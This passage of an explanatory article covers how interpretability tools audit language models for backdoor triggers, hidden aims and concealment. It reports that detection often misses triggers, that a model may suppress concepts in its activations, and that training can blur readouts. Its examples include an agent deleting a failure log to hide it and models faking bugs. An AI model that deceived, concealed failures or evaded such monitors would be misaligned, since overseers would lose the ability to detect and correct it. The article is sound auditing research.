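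The paper's abstract describes the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for language. The researchers qualify this in the text, because the direction for French is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The firmer conclusion is that probes that worked well on ordinary French missed a signal the model was using. The experiments on the signal's path didn't test whether Gaperon could name its own trigger if asked.

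A probe fitted to texts with and without the trigger might have found the signal, but only someone who already knew the trigger could fit one. Researchers who know a trigger can also weaken the backdoor it activates. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads cut a backdoor's success rate by more than 90%.

Auditors usually don't know in advance what they are looking for. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods on a range of backdoors, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for steering vectors that set off the planted behaviour, then compared them with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out the trigger. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger in toy settings, but none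 of their methods worked in realistic ones. A failed search for a trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

### The wrong layer

A concept that a tool can express may still be missing from the layer the tool reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs at two depths in the model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. The NLA trained just before the midpoint of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias, revealed the aim. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in most of the other Claude experiments, never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned individual biases. An auditor using that standard depth would have learned that the model tended to add chocolate to recipes, but not that it did so to please reward models.

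Nobody will know in advance which layer to read for an aim that arose by accident. Training NLAs at several depths would help, but each needs its own training run. The result may also depend on when training stops. Mentions of the hidden aim spiked about halfway through the NLA's training, and the researchers can't explain why. The spike may be noise in how they counted the mentions, or an NLA may get worse at describing one concept while it improves overall.

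The Jacobian lens (J-lens) can be applied at every layer, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 its lists are mostly noise in the first 38% of the network, where some important processing may happen. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that three sizes of Gaperon put the trigger together between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. If the J-lens is unreadable over a similar range in Gaperon, it would miss the point where the model recognizes the trigger. It might still detect the signal later, but only if the signal is in a word-like form by then.

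### What it costs to look everywhere

Reading every token at every layer would remove much of this uncertainty, but with an NLA it would take far too much computation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, using a component as large as the model under study. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about five million generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in audits, and they rule out reading every token while a commercial model is being trained with reinforcement learning.

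Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. This stage raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 at one layer.

A rough calculation shows how much less compute the other tools need. It assumes a model with 8 billion weights, activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and counts one multiplication per weight for each token processed.

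| Tool | Work needed to read one activation | Approximate multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One inner product | 4,000 |
| J-lens | One matrix multiplication, then a score for every token in the vocabulary | 430 million |
| NLA | 500 tokens of text from a copy of the model | 4 trillion |

The model performs about 8 billion multiplications for each token. A probe adds almost nothing, so it can check every token the model processes. The J-lens adds about 5% for each layer it reads. If researchers care about only one word, they can score an activation against that word's J-lens vector alone, which takes no more computation than a probe.

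A probe can find only the concept it was built for. If a probe for deception finds nothing at any of 10,000 tokens, the agent could still have been planning something that the probe doesn't classify as deception. An NLA that finds nothing at 50 of those tokens could have missed a plan at one of the other 9,950. It can also miss a thought at a token it does read, as it did in the blackmail test when the model was writing down its suspicion.

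Auditors can use a tool that needs little compute to decide where to run one that needs more, for example by having an NLA describe only the tokens with the highest probe scores. This makes better use of the NLA than random sampling if the probe works reasonably well. But the NLA can't correct the probe where its scores are low, because it never runs on those tokens.

### Whether a model can suppress a thought

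A model that knew about these tools might try to keep a concept out of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested something related by asking Claude to copy out a sentence while ignoring a particular concept. The concept almost never appeared in the J-lens readouts when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared more often when Claude was told to ignore it, though less often than when Claude was told to think about it. People told not to think of a white bear have the same difficulty. The stronger wording "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less than an instruction to ignore it.

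In a larger test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept was among the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. Claude copied the sentence perfectly each time, so its text gave no sign of the concept.

The readouts also contained words that look like a reaction to failing. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. In the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trained model was registering its own failure, but they haven't ruled out that the words were a reaction to the instruction.

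These results are only mildly reassuring for an auditor. An instruction not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge has to name it, and mentioning a concept in the prompt could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. A model hiding its own plan wouldn't face a prompt that named the plan. Claude also had no practice at this task. The experiments show that it can't reliably clear its J-space on request, but a model might learn to do so through training.

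### Training that changes the readout

Training can change what appears in the J-space, as the honesty experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. The method behind it is called *counterfactual reflection training*, because it trains a model on what it would write if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, had the model start each one, and cut it off at a random turn.
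2. They added a question asking the model to reflect on what it was doing.
3. They showed the model 20 of Anthropic's principles for Claude and had it write a reply that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to write the same reply without them. The training covered only this reply and none of the work on the task.

In the earlier test, the trained model was more honest about faked bugs even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the new ethical concepts undid about five-sixths of that improvement.

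This is good news about the model's behaviour, but it makes later readouts harder to interpret. Suppose "honestly" appears in the readout just before the model reports on a faked bug. In the original model, the word might be a sign that it was about to tell the truth. In the trained model, the word appears partly because training made it likely in such situations. It still goes with more honest reports on average, but an auditor can't assume that this holds in a new situation, where the model might have learned to produce the word without learning to be honest. The connection was already weaker in the test with the deceptive role, where removing the ethical concepts left part of the improvement in place.

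The new words could also hide others. An auditor usually reads only the top few entries in a J-lens list. If "ethical", "honest" and "truth" move into the top ten, "fake" could drop out of it without becoming weaker in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues show that the ethical words became more common, but they don't test whether the trained model's readouts still reveal a fabrication as reliably as before. One test would be to compare the strength of "fake" in the trained model's remaining dishonest reports with its strength in equally dishonest reports from the original model.

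Counterfactual reflection training doesn't reward or penalise the model for what a tool reads in its activations. Training a model directly against a readout may make that readout less reliable, because the model could learn to represent the same aim in a form the tool doesn't detect.

### When several tools find nothing

How much an empty reading should reassure an auditor depends on how often the tools would miss a bad intention that was really there. Let $p$ be the probability of such an intention before anyone reads the activations, and $m$ the chance that the tools miss it. If the tools never raise false alarms, the probability that remains after they find nothing is

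$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and each tool misses 20% of bad intentions. If three tools make mistakes independently, all three miss a bad intention 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But suppose 30% of bad intentions are unreadable to all three tools, and the tools make independent mistakes only on the rest. The table shows the probability that remains in each case.

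| | After one tool finds nothing | After three tools find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are independent | 2.2% | 0.09% |
| 30% of intentions are unreadable to every tool | 4.7% | 3.3% |

In the second case, even a hundred more tools with the same blind spot would leave the probability above 3%. So the auditor gains more from a tool that fails in different ways than from another of the same kind. The J-lens and an NLA both produce words, so they might both miss a trigger that has no verbal form. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders don't need the model to be able to express a concept, but they can miss information that isn't stored along a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an NLA could in principle pick up some of that information.

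Auditors can estimate the miss rate $m$ by running the same tools on models with planted aims and counting how often they miss those aims. The estimate will probably be too low, because planted aims tend to be easier to read than ones that arise by accident.

An auditor can also get evidence from the agent's behavior, without reading its activations. For the deleted log, the auditor could repeat the task many times and tell the agent in half of the runs that a reviewer already has a copy. An agent that wants to hide the failure has less reason to delete the file in those runs, while one that only wants disk space has as much reason as before. If the agent deletes the log equally often either way, that counts against concealment, even if no tool could have read such an aim from the activations. However, the test requires the agent to believe that the copy exists, and an agent that deletes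 failed logs out of habit would also delete them equally often.

Suppose the log test shows no difference, a probe finds nothing at any token, and the J-lens and NLAs at several depths find nothing around the deletion. If the same tools have detected similar aims in other models, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent probably wasn't working out how to hide the failure. That conclusion applies only to this agent on this task, and it doesn't rule out a habit of deleting evidence or a trigger that none of the test prompts contained.
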